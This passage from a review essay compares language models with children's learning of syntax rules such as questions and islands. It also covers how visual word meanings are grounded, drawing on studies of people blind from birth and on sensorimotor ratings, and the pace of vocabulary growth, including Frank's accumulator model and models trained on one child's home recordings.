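The children produced sentences or acted them out, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the models'. A score of 38 per cent, for example, is not worse than guessing when a child has to produce the question. The children's improvement is more informative than their scores. Within a year or two, they went from making frequent mistakes to answering mostly correctly, both on questions and on islands inside noun phrases. The models made no comparable progress on questions between 10 and 100 million words of training text, and reached only 65.4 per cent on islands inside noun phrases.

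An earlier experiment on questions had an even worse result. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore and colleagues trained a Transformer and a recurrent network on about 9.6 million words from CHILDES. They then taught the models to turn statements into questions, using only sentences for which the linear and structural rules agree. They tested the models on sentences like "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike", where the structural rule fronts "does" and the linear rule fronts "doesn't". According to Bazin and colleagues, the Transformer favoured the structural choice in 26 per cent of cases and the recurrent network in 15 per cent. The models had therefore learned to prefer the wrong rule, whereas the PoSH-Bench models had almost no preference.

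### Gaps that depend on other gaps

Islands have exceptions, and these are harder still. Compare two questions:

- Which article did you file without reading?
- Which article did you file the report without reading?

The second sentence is ungrammatical because "without reading" is an island, so "which article" can't be the thing read. In the first, "which article" can be the thing read because it is also the thing filed. Linguists call the missing object of "reading" a parasitic gap because it depends on the other gap. A learner therefore can't master the pattern just by avoiding islands.

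In 2024 Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested the two models from *How poor is the stimulus?* on thousands of such pairs. They also tested coordinated phrases, such as "Which article did you file and read?", where the question word has to apply to both verbs. Bazin and colleagues give these scores:

| Model | Parasitic gaps | Coordinated phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 31% | 69% |
| Recurrent network | 49% | 21% |

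Bazin and colleagues call this a clear failure, which is a fair summary, although the Transformer did better than chance on coordinated phrases. The scores well below 50 per cent show a systematic preference for the ungrammatical version rather than a failure to learn anything. Lan and colleagues also found weaknesses on these exceptions in models with much more training, so the cause may not be simply that 9.6 million words are too few.

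### Learning rare patterns from common ones

Other experiments show that a model can learn a rare pattern without any examples of it in the training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" oddly introduces a plural. They removed every phrase of this kind from a body of text about the size of that used in BabyLM, then trained models on the rest. The models still learned the pattern better than altered versions of it with the words in an unnatural order.

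Misra and Mahowald then also removed related patterns to find out where the knowledge came from. Phrases like "a few days" helped, presumably because they also put "a" before a plural. Such phrases are indirect evidence, and the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument has to show that indirect evidence is insufficient, not just that direct examples are rare.

Patil and colleagues (2024) used the same method more broadly. They filtered particular constructions out of the training text and found that models could still handle many of the corresponding BLiMP contrasts, including some about binding and islands. Their text was written for adults, which makes the result less relevant to children. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models from the 2024 BabyLM Challenge had learned a wide variety of constructions from amounts of text that a child could plausibly encounter.

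These successes are compatible with the failures on questions. "A few days" differs from "a beautiful five days" in only a couple of words, so knowledge of one transfers easily to the other. Simple questions like "Is the girl tired?" are common, but they fit the linear rule just as well as the structural one. Indirect learning therefore depends on whether the familiar sentences favour the right rule.

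### What built-in preferences added

If the models lack a useful inductive bias, supplying one should help. Yang and colleagues tried three such biases on a small Transformer that they trained on 10 million filtered words.

The mildest was to train the model, before it saw any English, to predict strings containing several kinds of bracket, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. This gave it experience with connections between distant symbols without teaching it anything about English.

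The Tree-Planted Transformer had a stronger bias. Its training encouraged the model to attend to words that were close together in the sentence's grammatical structure, even when other words stood between them. An automatic parser supplied the structures, which was considerable help, since children don't get labelled sentence diagrams.

The third imitated a young child's limited memory. It reduced the attention the model gave to a word d positions back by an amount that shrank with each pass t through the text:

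penalty = d × 0.6ᵗ

For a word ten positions back, the penalty is 6 when t is 1, about 0.78 when t is 5 and 0.06 when t is 10. Because attention depends exponentially on these scores, a penalty of 6 divides the word's weight by about 400 relative to a word with no penalty, while a penalty of 0.06 barely changes it. The model therefore attends mostly to nearby words at first and gradually attends to more of the sentence.

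The Tree-Planted Transformer did best on BLiMP and two other general grammar tests, followed by the models with the memory limit. On PoSH-Bench, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The grammatical structures helped with questions and binding, while bracket practice combined with the memory limit helped with islands. No single bias closed the gap with children.

Explicit structure helped with questions, as generative linguists' theory would predict. But a learner whose attention followed grammatical structure still didn't become as good as a child, so a preference for structure may be only part of what is missing. Yang and colleagues may also have implemented the right bias in the wrong way. They tested one version of each bias and used the same training settings throughout.

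### Whether child-directed speech helps

Child-directed speech is simpler and more repetitive than writing for adults, so it might be easier to learn from, but the evidence is mixed. Bazin and colleagues report that Padovani and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 4.3 million words from either CHILDES or Wikipedia. Both models scored 61 per cent on BLiMP and 61 per cent on Zorro, whose simple vocabulary ought to have favoured the CHILDES model.

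Yang and colleagues conclude that text resembling a child's input was better than Wikipedia for learning the rules in PoSH-Bench. Most of the advantage came from "wanna", which appears in only 0.011 per cent of the sentences in their largest Wikipedia set. On questions, the Wikipedia models had higher raw scores, between 58.7 and 61.0 per cent, while the models trained on child-like text never scored above 55.7.

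Repetition with small changes may be one useful feature of talk to children. A parent might say "Get the ball. Can you get the ball? Go and get it." *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* describes work by Haga and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 for sets of paraphrases like these and mixed them into the training text. Changing the proportion of paraphrases in the text could improve a model's scores, but the relationship was not straightforward.

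Some researchers have trained models on the speech around individual children. Wang and colleagues (2023) used transcripts from one child's head-mounted camera. Their networks grouped nouns and verbs separately and learned some contrasts, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. In *Baby Scale*, results varied considerably between models trained on different children's home recordings. Almost all children learn the grammar of their language despite such differences, which suggests that they depend less than these models on the particular sentences they hear. But the recordings are only samples of each child's input, so some of the variation may come from what the cameras missed.

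Bazin and colleagues infer from the mixed results that children and language models learn by different computations. They argue that if the models learned as children do, training them on text more like a child's input should make a noticeable difference. But they acknowledge that children in some communities learn to talk despite hearing very little speech addressed to them, which weakens the inference. A text-only model could also fail to benefit from speech addressed to children because it gets the words without the tone of voice and shared attention.

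### Two readings of the same results

Yang and colleagues conclude that inborn syntax is not the only possible route to these rules, because Transformers learned something about them from 10 million words that contained no direct evidence for them. They add that models still learn less efficiently than children and probably need other biases. Bazin and colleagues, who include the PoSH-Bench results in their review, conclude that language models have neither refuted nor proved the argument for inborn constraints.

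These conclusions are compatible because they answer slightly different questions. Yang and colleagues ask whether the text contains usable evidence, while Bazin and colleagues ask whether any model has used such evidence to reach a roughly human level, which they take to be a score of about 90 per cent.

| Claim | What the results suggest |
|---|---|
| Learnable in principle | The original GPT-2 did well on islands and fairly well on questions after much more text, so text alone can teach at least a good part of these rules |
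| Learnable from a child's amount | The evidence is encouraging for some islands, but no model has learned to form questions reliably |
| Same knowledge | The models don't match children, who master questions and islands inside noun phrases |
| Same means | The models' progress looks different from children's, but differences in input could explain part of this |

Yang and colleagues mainly address the second claim. Their evidence weakens the idea that a general-purpose learner could make no progress with a child's amount of text. But the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is that such a learner couldn't *reliably* settle on the right rule, and a score of 54 per cent on questions is not a counterexample. Their conclusion is easier to defend for islands introduced by words like "after" than for questions, the phenomenon that made the argument famous.

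Bazin and colleagues also address the second claim, but their demand for near-human scores involves the third, and their point about child-directed speech concerns the fourth. They are right that the refutation some supporters of language models have announced hasn't happened.

The models may fall short because they don't know what the sentences mean, rather than because they lack an inborn preference for structural rules. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yedetore and Kim in which Transformers became more likely to learn structural rules when they were trained on the meanings of sentences as well as the words.

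## How much of word meaning can be learned from text

People blind from birth are the closest human comparison to a text-only model for words like "red" and "sparkle". They have never seen a colour, so whatever they know about colours must come from what other people say or from their own reasoning.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

The classic study is a 1985 book by the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman. It describes a blind girl called Kelli who knew at the age of four that physical objects have colours, that ideas don't, and that only eyes can detect colour. She also knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) cites the same book for the finding that blind children's grammar develops on the same timetable as sighted children's. The gaps it mentions are narrow, with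 blind children knowing fewer words for things that people see but seldom touch, such as "flag" and "moon".

Blind adults know a good deal about the meanings of visual words. Many can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a survey of research on abstract concepts. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* notes that blind and sighted people judge the similarity in meaning of words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically.

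Blind people may know what things look like because they remember what sighted people tell them. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this on 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults. In one task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture or colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the blind and sighted results. They also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles, giving higher scores when people used few words and chose the same ones as each other.

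| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, where they would be expected to agree most if they learned mainly from descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear differed most in shape from the other two, 70 per cent of sighted participants chose the wolf, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the gorilla. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. They were also more likely than sighted participants to say, correctly, that sharks have scales (55 per cent against 20), which are too fine to see easily. This kind of inference is little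 help with colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

Another possibility is that people seldom mention animals' colours in a useful way. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk about these colours less, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colours.

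*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 follow-up that gave the inference account more support. All the sighted participants gave the usual colours for things like bananas and polar bears, but only about half the blind participants did. Yet both groups thought two stop signs were more likely than two cars to be the same colour. In posts collected in *theories of color among blind people* (2021), Judy Kim argues that people are more likely to learn an explanation of why things have colours than arbitrary facts about which colour goes with which object.

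### Why the parallel is only partial

Blind people learn from touch, hearing, movement and company as well as from words. When someone tells a blind child to look at a toy, the child may explore it by hand, so even "look" is connected to perception. The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, because they had already learned about shapes by touch, but could not learn its colour. The high agreement about animal shapes is therefore weak evidence of what a learner could get from words alone.

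Colour is a better comparison because no other sense detects it. But a blind person who hears that red is a "hot" colour has felt heat, and can ask what the speaker meant. A text-only model has neither advantage, although it has far more text.

Even for colour, seeing seems to add something. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind since early life also judged red heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did. In *Embodied language of emotions*, participants linked emotions to parts of the body. Their answers correlated with patterns of word use in Italian text at 0.38 for people blind from birth and 0.29 for sighted people. Blind people may therefore depend more on language, although word use explained only a small part of either group's answers.

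### Colours and directions in language models

In 2021 Abdou and colleagues took models trained on text and compared their representations of colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two points reflects how different the colours look. Words for similar colours tended to have similar representations, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

In 2022, Patel and Pavlick tested whether a model could connect colour and direction words to something outside ordinary text. They gave GPT-3 a few examples of colour names paired with numerical codes for the colours, then tested it on other colours. For directions, they used small grids made of typed characters. After seeing which position counted as "left", for example, the model had to work out "right". GPT-3 could often do this, while smaller models struggled.

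GPT-3's training data probably included colour codes, since web pages are full of them. To rule out simple recall, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colours and directions, so that each word had a new position but the relations among the words stayed the same. GPT-3 did much better with these rotations than with a random rearrangement, which suggests that it was using the relations. It still needed the examples, and a grid of typed characters is very different from a physical room.

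Later models can name the colours of many more things. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, whereas less capable models sometimes give a colour that people find worth mentioning, such as "green" for bananas. This is nearly the reverse of what blind people find easy. A model can store vast numbers of arbitrary facts, so naming colours correctly doesn't show that it understands why things have those colours.

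Hauptman and colleagues tested that understanding more directly. They asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. Bright colours serve a purpose in half of the objects, such as a fairy-tale book, but not in the others, such as an instruction manual. Blind adults, sighted adults and GPT-4 all gave higher estimates for the first kind. Individual blind people's estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group and at 0.50 with GPT-4's. For sighted people, the average correlations were 0.72 and 0.50.

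GPT-4's estimates were similar to people's, with some odd exceptions. Its estimate of how many colours scrapbooking tape comes in was 4.75 standard deviations above its average, while both groups of people put the tape near the middle. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that language contains information about how colourful things are, but that people and models probably extract it differently.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

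Colour is a small part of what people know about words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on 4,442 English words and 18 features. They took the human ratings from two existing collections:

- **Seven features not directly about the senses or movement**, from 829 people: how good or bad the word is, how exciting, how much in control it makes people feel, its size, its association with men or women, how concrete it is and how easy it is to imagine.
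- **Six sensory features**, from a second group of 3,500 people: how much they experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body.
- **Five motor features**, from the same group: how much they experience it through actions of the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, torso, and the rest of the head.

The researchers gave four models almost the same instructions. When asked how much they experienced things through the senses, the models answered that they had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead.

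GPT-3.5's ratings of how good or bad words are correlated at 0.90 with people's ratings. Its ratings for the senses matched people's much less closely. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives correlations of 0.27 for sight and 0.38 for the foot or leg.

People don't fully agree with each other, so Xu and colleagues also compared each model with individual people. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that a model was less similar to a person than people were to one another.

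| Model | Training, according to Xu and colleagues | Other features (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing ratings one feature at a time can miss how features combine. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but overall pasta is more like noodles. Xu and colleagues therefore treated each word's ratings as a vector, measured the distances between words, and checked whether the models' distances matched people's. For the two OpenAI models, the match was only slightly worse for sensory features than for non-sensory ones, but much worse for motor features. For the two Google models, it was much worse for both sensory and motor features, with no clear difference between the two types. The researchers describe a gradual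 decline from non-sensory to sensory to motor features, which fits OpenAI's models better than Google's.

They suggest that movement might be especially difficult because people may seldom describe how they move, or because knowledge of movement may depend more on doing things.

### Whether images made the difference

To test whether images helped, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each feature was related to sight in the human ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the features most closely related to sight, as expected if images helped. The relation to sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26 per cent in Gemini's gains over PaLM. GPT-4 also improved on touch, perhaps because people learn about shapes through both sight and touch, and knowledge from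 one carries over to the other.

We would expect this pattern if images helped, but the models differed in many other ways. Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 had learned from images. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they tested as trained only on text. Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, did about as well as GPT-4. They take this as confirmation that the senses are difficult for models, but DeepSeek trained that model on text, so the result also weakens the argument that GPT-4 needed images to do so well.

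Training on images doesn't guarantee good ratings either. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) reports that sight ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model that accepts pictures, had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) used a different test, about contrasts between sensory words, and found that models trained with images did no better than comparable text-only ones. BERT, an old text-only model, had the best score on that test, 72 per cent.

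A poor rating may also come from misunderstanding the scale. Someone can know that people kick footballs and still be unsure how to rate, from 0 to 5, how much people "experience" a football with the foot. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings, then tested it on 1,572 English words. They compared distances between words, much as Xu and colleagues had. The correlation with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after training on English ratings, and to 0.58 after training on Dutch ones. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved the match on motor features, from 0.11 to 0.35.

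A model can't learn what a word means from ratings of other words, so it must already have had enough information about the test words to apply what it had learned. Part of the original gap therefore probably arose because the model didn't use the scale as people do. But training on the same kind of information in question-and-answer form helped much less, so the model may have learned how to do one task rather than learned more about the senses.

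Ratings can also overstate how similar a model is to people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on abstract concepts. The models matched people better when rating how a concept relates to the senses and feelings than when freely listing its properties. It is evidently easier for a model to recognize that a word relates to a feeling than to mention the feeling unprompted.

### What text and pictures have in common

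Another approach compares what models learn from text with what other models learn from pictures. Both kinds of model represent each item as a vector. If a text model puts "dog" closer to "wolf" than to "lorry", and a picture model puts photos of dogs closer to photos of wolves than to those of lorries, the two share some structure, even though the vectors themselves look nothing alike.

Ramidi and Scharp review many such comparisons in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) and conclude that the shared structure is real. In one of them, Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner some words it could already match to pictures, then two new words and two new pictures. The learner paired the new words and pictures so that the similarities among all the words best matched the similarities among all the pictures. It was right about 80 per cent of the time when it knew 21 concepts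 and about 90 per cent when it knew 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Du and colleagues used choices instead of vectors. They collected 4.7 million judgements from people and two models about which of several objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects. One model was a version of ChatGPT that used text, and the other could also use images. The structure behind both models' choices was similar to that behind people's.

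It is less clear why text and pictures should agree. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical representation of reality. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows of real things. Ramidi and Scharp accept that the structure is shared but reject this explanation. For example, "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese equivalent has similar neighbours, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. Dragons don't exist, so this agreement can't come from real dragons and presumably comes from the people who tell the stories and draw the pictures.

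### Swapping the colour words

All these comparisons concern relations among meanings, which are what matter in a conceptual-role theory. But a learner could get every relation right and still be wrong about which thing each word refers to.

Suppose a language has only six colour words, spaced evenly round a circle in the order red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple. A learner knows only how many steps apart any two of them are. Now suppose every word moves to the opposite side of the circle.

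| Word | Usual meaning | Swapped meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | red | green |
| "orange" | orange | blue |
| "yellow" | yellow | purple |
| "green" | green | red |
| "blue" | blue | orange |
| "purple" | purple | yellow |

"Red" and "orange" are still one step apart, because green and blue are neighbours too. "Orange is between red and yellow" is still true, although it now means that blue is between green and purple. If d is the distance between two colours and σ is the swap, then for any colours a and b:

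d(σ(a), σ(b)) = d(a, b)

The learner therefore cannot work out from statements about distances which meanings are the usual ones. But with the meanings swapped, someone who asked for a red apple would get a green one.

The learner can still infer a great deal from the relations. There are 720 ways to match six words to six colours, but only 12 of them, the six rotations of the circle and their mirror images, preserve every distance. If someone then points to something red and says "red", two are left. Pointing to something orange and saying "orange" leaves only one. Two examples are therefore enough for all six words, which is why a few examples helped so much in Patel and Pavlick's experiment.

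### Whether anyone would notice the swap

Real colours are not evenly spaced, and people say much more about them than how far apart they are. Suppose the learner also reads that yellow is the lightest of the six. Only two of the 12 matchings pair "yellow" with yellow, the usual one and a mirror image that swaps red with blue and orange with green. Reading that red is hot and blue is cold rules out the mirror image too. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, report that many people blind from birth make associations like these.

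One could preserve the swap by exchanging "hot" and "cold" as well. But then "fire" would have to refer to something cold and "ice" to something hot, although people cook over fires and skate on ice. Each change requires another, until the swapped language no longer describes anything in the world. On this view, the structure of a whole language is too irregular for anyone to swap its words unnoticed.

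If so, it should be possible to match words to pictures without any examples of correct pairs. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues tried this with ten kinds of object. Out of 3,628,800 possible matchings, the researchers looked for the one in which the similarities between words agreed best with the similarities between pictures. In the most successful cases, that matching was entirely correct. A method that could also handle larger sets labelled 51 per cent of the pictures correctly in a standard test, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Roads and Love had earlier found that the correct matching stands out more clearly as the number of concepts grows, as expected if irregularity rules out swaps.

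This partly answers Bender and Koller's thought experiment about a model with English text and unlabelled photos, since the link they thought was missing can sometimes be recovered. But the method got nearly half the pictures wrong, and the researchers decided what to match. They assumed that the words and pictures were about the same things, and that words close to each other would match pictures close to each other.

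The mathematician Max Newman explained in 1928 why such assumptions matter. Bertrand Russell had suggested that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any large enough collection of things can have any structure if one is free to choose the relations. An irregular structure therefore rules out swapping "red" and "green" only if "lighter" and "hotter" keep their usual meanings, or if there is some reason to prefer natural relations to contrived ones. A preference for simple explanations might provide that reason.

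A text-only model has no pictures to match with its words. Its knowledge of "red" might be detailed enough for someone to connect the word to the right colour, but until someone does, the model can't tell a red card from a green one. If words refer through the community that uses them, the model's "red" may still refer to red, as a blind person's does.

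## Whether models learn words at the pace and in the order children do

English-speaking toddlers usually say "ball" before "the", although adults say "the" far more often. If text-only models learned words in the same order and at the same pace as children, that would suggest that both learn them by the same method. The evidence would be weak, though, if any learner would find the same words easy.

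### Which words come first

In 2022 Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen tracked about 600 words through the training of four language models, two Transformers and two recurrent networks, on books and Wikipedia. They considered that a model had learned a word once the word's surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest level. For children, they used the age at which half of parents reported that their child said the word.

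Children and language models both learned frequent words earlier, but frequency had a far larger effect on the models. Early in training, the models' predictions reflected little more than how common each word was. Both took longer to learn words that usually occur in long sentences. Children also tend to learn short words and words for concrete things early, but the models showed neither tendency.

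We would expect these results if children learn the word "ball" partly by seeing and handling balls. But encyclopedias mention governments more often than balls, so some of the difference may come from the training text. The measures also differ, since a model can predict a common word without having learned much about its meaning, while a child who says a word usually has some use for it.

Later work with more suitable text found a closer connection for some kinds of words. In 2023 Eva Portelance and colleagues trained models on child-directed speech in five languages and measured how predictable each word was in context. Children learned the more predictable verbs, adjectives and function words earlier, even after the researchers accounted for frequency and concreteness. Predictability didn't help explain when children learned nouns. Context may therefore matter most for words like "give"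 and "under", which are hard to learn by looking at an object.

In 2023, Linnea Evanson and colleagues studied whether language models learn grammar in the same order as children. They trained 48 GPT-2 models from scratch, gave them 96 tests throughout training, and compared the results with the speech of 54 children aged 18 months to six years. The models acquired skills in a consistent order, which matched the children's order in some respects but not others. The models learned the skills in parallel, and even those they mastered last began improving in the first steps of training.

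Simple sentences are easier than sentences with relative clauses for almost any learner, so it is not surprising that models and children learn in a partly similar order. The pace of learning may be more informative.

### Whether children's learning speeds up

Children's vocabularies grow slowly at first and then much faster, which could happen even if children didn't get better at learning words. Suppose a few words take 100 hearings to learn and most take about 1,000. A child who hears every word at the same steady rate will learn a few words early and then, much later, many at about the same time. The psychologist Bob McMurray used this kind of reasoning in 2007 to argue that the vocabulary "explosion" needs no special explanation.

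Psychologists call this an accumulator model. Each word is like a bucket, each hearing adds a drop, and the child learns the word when the bucket is full. Frank asked whether the drops stay the same size as children get older. The probability that a child says a word depends on the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

P(says the word) = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

Ability grows with age t, in months:

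θ(t) = ξ + κ log(t/18) + log H

Here ξ is the child's learning efficiency, H is the number of waking hours in a month, which Frank treats as constant, and κ is the acceleration exponent. The odds of saying a word grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ. The drops stay the same size if κ is 1 and get bigger over time if κ is greater than 1.

The difference is large. Suppose a child has a 10 per cent chance of saying a particular word at 18 months:

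| Exponent κ | 18 months | 24 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| 12 | 10% | 78% | 98% |

Frank fitted the model to five datasets covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Three of the datasets came from the United States, one from Norway and one from Japan. Parents had filled in the MacArthur–Bates inventory, a standard checklist of early words, at least three times per child. The average exponent ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and Frank estimates that 99.5 per cent of children have an exponent above 1. He also tested the model on 371 Norwegian children by predicting each child's next checklist from the five before it, and allowing for acceleration improved the prediction for 92 per cent of them.

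Constant drops fit so badly because they make children learn rare words far too late. Suppose two words are equally difficult, but children hear one a tenth as often. With constant drops, a child who says the common word at 14 months won't say the rare one until 140 months, nearly age twelve. With an exponent of 12, the child says it at about 17 months. When Frank fixed the exponent at 1, the fitted model placed the checklist words at ages from 5 to 254 months.

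Frank estimates that the number of times a child hears a word before saying it falls steeply with age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

### Models on the same scale

To compare models with children, Frank trained GPT-2 small models on CHILDES transcripts and tracked the surprisal of 609 words from the checklist. One set of measurements tracked models over repeated passes through the same 24 million words. The other compared 180 separate models trained on between half a million and 24 million words. The exponent was about 1 in both cases.

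Doubling a model's training data removed about 20 per cent of the surprisal that more training could remove, whether it started with a little data or a lot. Children gained more from additional input as they got older. But Frank calculated those gains from the fitted accumulator model, so they are not independent evidence that children's learning accelerates.

Frank's use of different formulas for children and models is open to objection, so Frank also fitted the models' formula to the children's data. In two of the American datasets, the typical exponents were 10.2 and 8.2, or 10.4 and 13.2 after correcting for averaging many children together.

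The formulas now match, but they still describe different quantities. Surprisal falls gradually, while a parent either ticks a word on a checklist or doesn't. If a child never said a word after 900 hearings and always said it after 1,100, the child's curve would be very steep even if each hearing added the same amount of learning. The models' curves would also be steeper if Frank had recorded only whether surprisal had fallen below some cut-off.

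The steepness of the curves therefore can't establish how much children's learning accelerates. The argument from rare words is better evidence that it does accelerate, because it doesn't depend on how abruptly children accumulate enough exposure to learn a word. Without acceleration, there would have to be some other reason that rare words need far fewer hearings. Frank acknowledges that the evidence comes from a statistical fit rather than an experiment, and that parents' reports partly reflect how much a child talks.

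### Why the drops might get bigger

One explanation is that as children mature, their memory improves and they process speech faster, so they can get more from each sentence. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026) combined data from many studies and found that children's word recognition improves continuously from infancy to age five and is closely tied to early vocabulary. This supports the explanation, but a larger vocabulary could also improve word recognition, since knowing more words should make speech easier to follow.

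Children may also get better at learning words as they develop skills that make later sentences more informative. A child who knows "cup" and sees a cup beside a whisk can guess what "whisk" means on hearing "Pass me the whisk". Children can also use grammar as a clue to what a verb means, and a speaker's apparent aims as a clue to what the speaker is talking about.

The simplest version of this explanation has a problem. Frank cites a 2009 study by Mitchell and McMurray, who added a rule to an accumulator model so that known words made new ones easier to learn. The rule changed the timing and shape of vocabulary growth but couldn't create acceleration by itself. Learning to learn may therefore have to involve more than a growing vocabulary, such as better ways of working out what people mean.

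Changes in the amount of speech are a less likely cause. In four sets of recordings, Frank found no significant rise with age in the number of words children heard per hour. Frank also thinks the order of the input is probably not responsible, because parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and arranging training text from simple to complex hasn't helped models. Richer interaction between parents and older children remains a possible cause.

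A standard language model doesn't mature, although large ones can learn from examples in their context. Frank notes that this ability usually appears only after far more training than a child gets, but that training aimed at learning new words may produce it sooner. A constant return is therefore a finding about ordinary training on text, and other methods might avoid it.

### A model trained on eight children's home speech

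Another study seems to point the other way. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on the speech around each of eight American children, and the models' vocabularies grew much as the children's did. *Science* has since published the study, according to the Russian science magazine N + 1 (Kuznetsova-Fantoni, 2026).

*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually complete recordings from 15 homes. Cameras and microphones in the main living areas recorded 12 to 14 hours a day for a median of 944 days, while parents filled in vocabulary checklists every month. Automatic transcription produced between 6 and 27 million words for each of the eight children in the modelling study.

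Each model began with random parameters and had no images, phonemes (speech sounds) or words built in. It learned in the following way:

1. One part, the encoder, learned to sort sound into 512 kinds of unit, using slices of 20 milliseconds.
2. Another part, the decoder, learned to predict the next unit from those before it.
3. The model received the speech in its original order, one day at a time. The researchers increased the daily amount from two hours in early infancy to eight hours at 14 months.
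4. At the end of each day, the model went over speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to come up again. Raviv and colleagues intended this replay to imitate the way memories settle during sleep.

After about 15 months of simulated development, the model for a child the researchers call Coral had units that corresponded to 38 of the 39 English phonemes. By 24 months, it had met their criterion for thousands of words, including nearly all of the 649 on the checklist. Across the eight children, the times at which the models reached vocabulary milestones differed by an average of 22 days from those on the children's fitted curves.

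The number of words the models learned depended heavily on the amount of speech they received. With 10 per cent of the daily recordings, Coral's model learned none of the checklist words in two years. With 30 per cent, it learned 80, and with 70 per cent, it learned about nine-tenths as many as it did with all the recordings. Raviv and colleagues conclude that recordings this dense are essential for training such a model.

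Children may need less speech than models do to learn words. Coral's home supplied roughly 10 million words a year, and 30 per cent of that is about 250,000 words a month, well within Frank's range for real children, which starts at 100,000. A model that learns only 80 common words from two years of speech at that rate is probably a less efficient learner than a child.

Replay was just as important. The model learned words poorly when it heard each day's speech only once or replayed it only a few times. It needed about 25 to 30 rounds, counting the first hearing. For a day with eight hours of speech, 24 extra rounds would last 192 hours at normal speed. Children's brains appear to reactivate recent experience during sleep, but they can't play back whole days this way. The result doesn't establish whether children get an equivalent benefit from sleep.

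### What counted as a learned word

Parents reported whether a child understood a word, whereas Raviv and colleagues counted a word as learned once the model had successfully predicted its sounds in 15 different places in recordings it had not yet trained on. A person who had memorized a song in an unknown language could pass this kind of test. The model had no access to balls or to people's reasons for mentioning them, so its success with "ball" shows only that it had learned a sequence of sounds and something about the contexts where it occurs.

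The criterion is also fairly lenient. A prediction could count even if the model gave the units in a word a probability only a little above 5 per cent, as long as that probability stayed fairly steady. That is much better than guessing among 512 units, but still low. The scoring program also took the beginning of each word from the transcript, so the model didn't have to find word boundaries to get credit. Raviv and colleagues varied several of these settings and report that the growth curves remained similar.

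The children's curves have gaps too. Parents stopped reporting comprehension at 16 months, and the researchers extended the curves from there. Coral's parents reported 97 words at 12 months, but the 632 words at 24 months are a projection. For three other children, the recordings ended early, so the researchers also had to project the models' curves. Some of the agreement between the children's and the models' curves is therefore between two projections.

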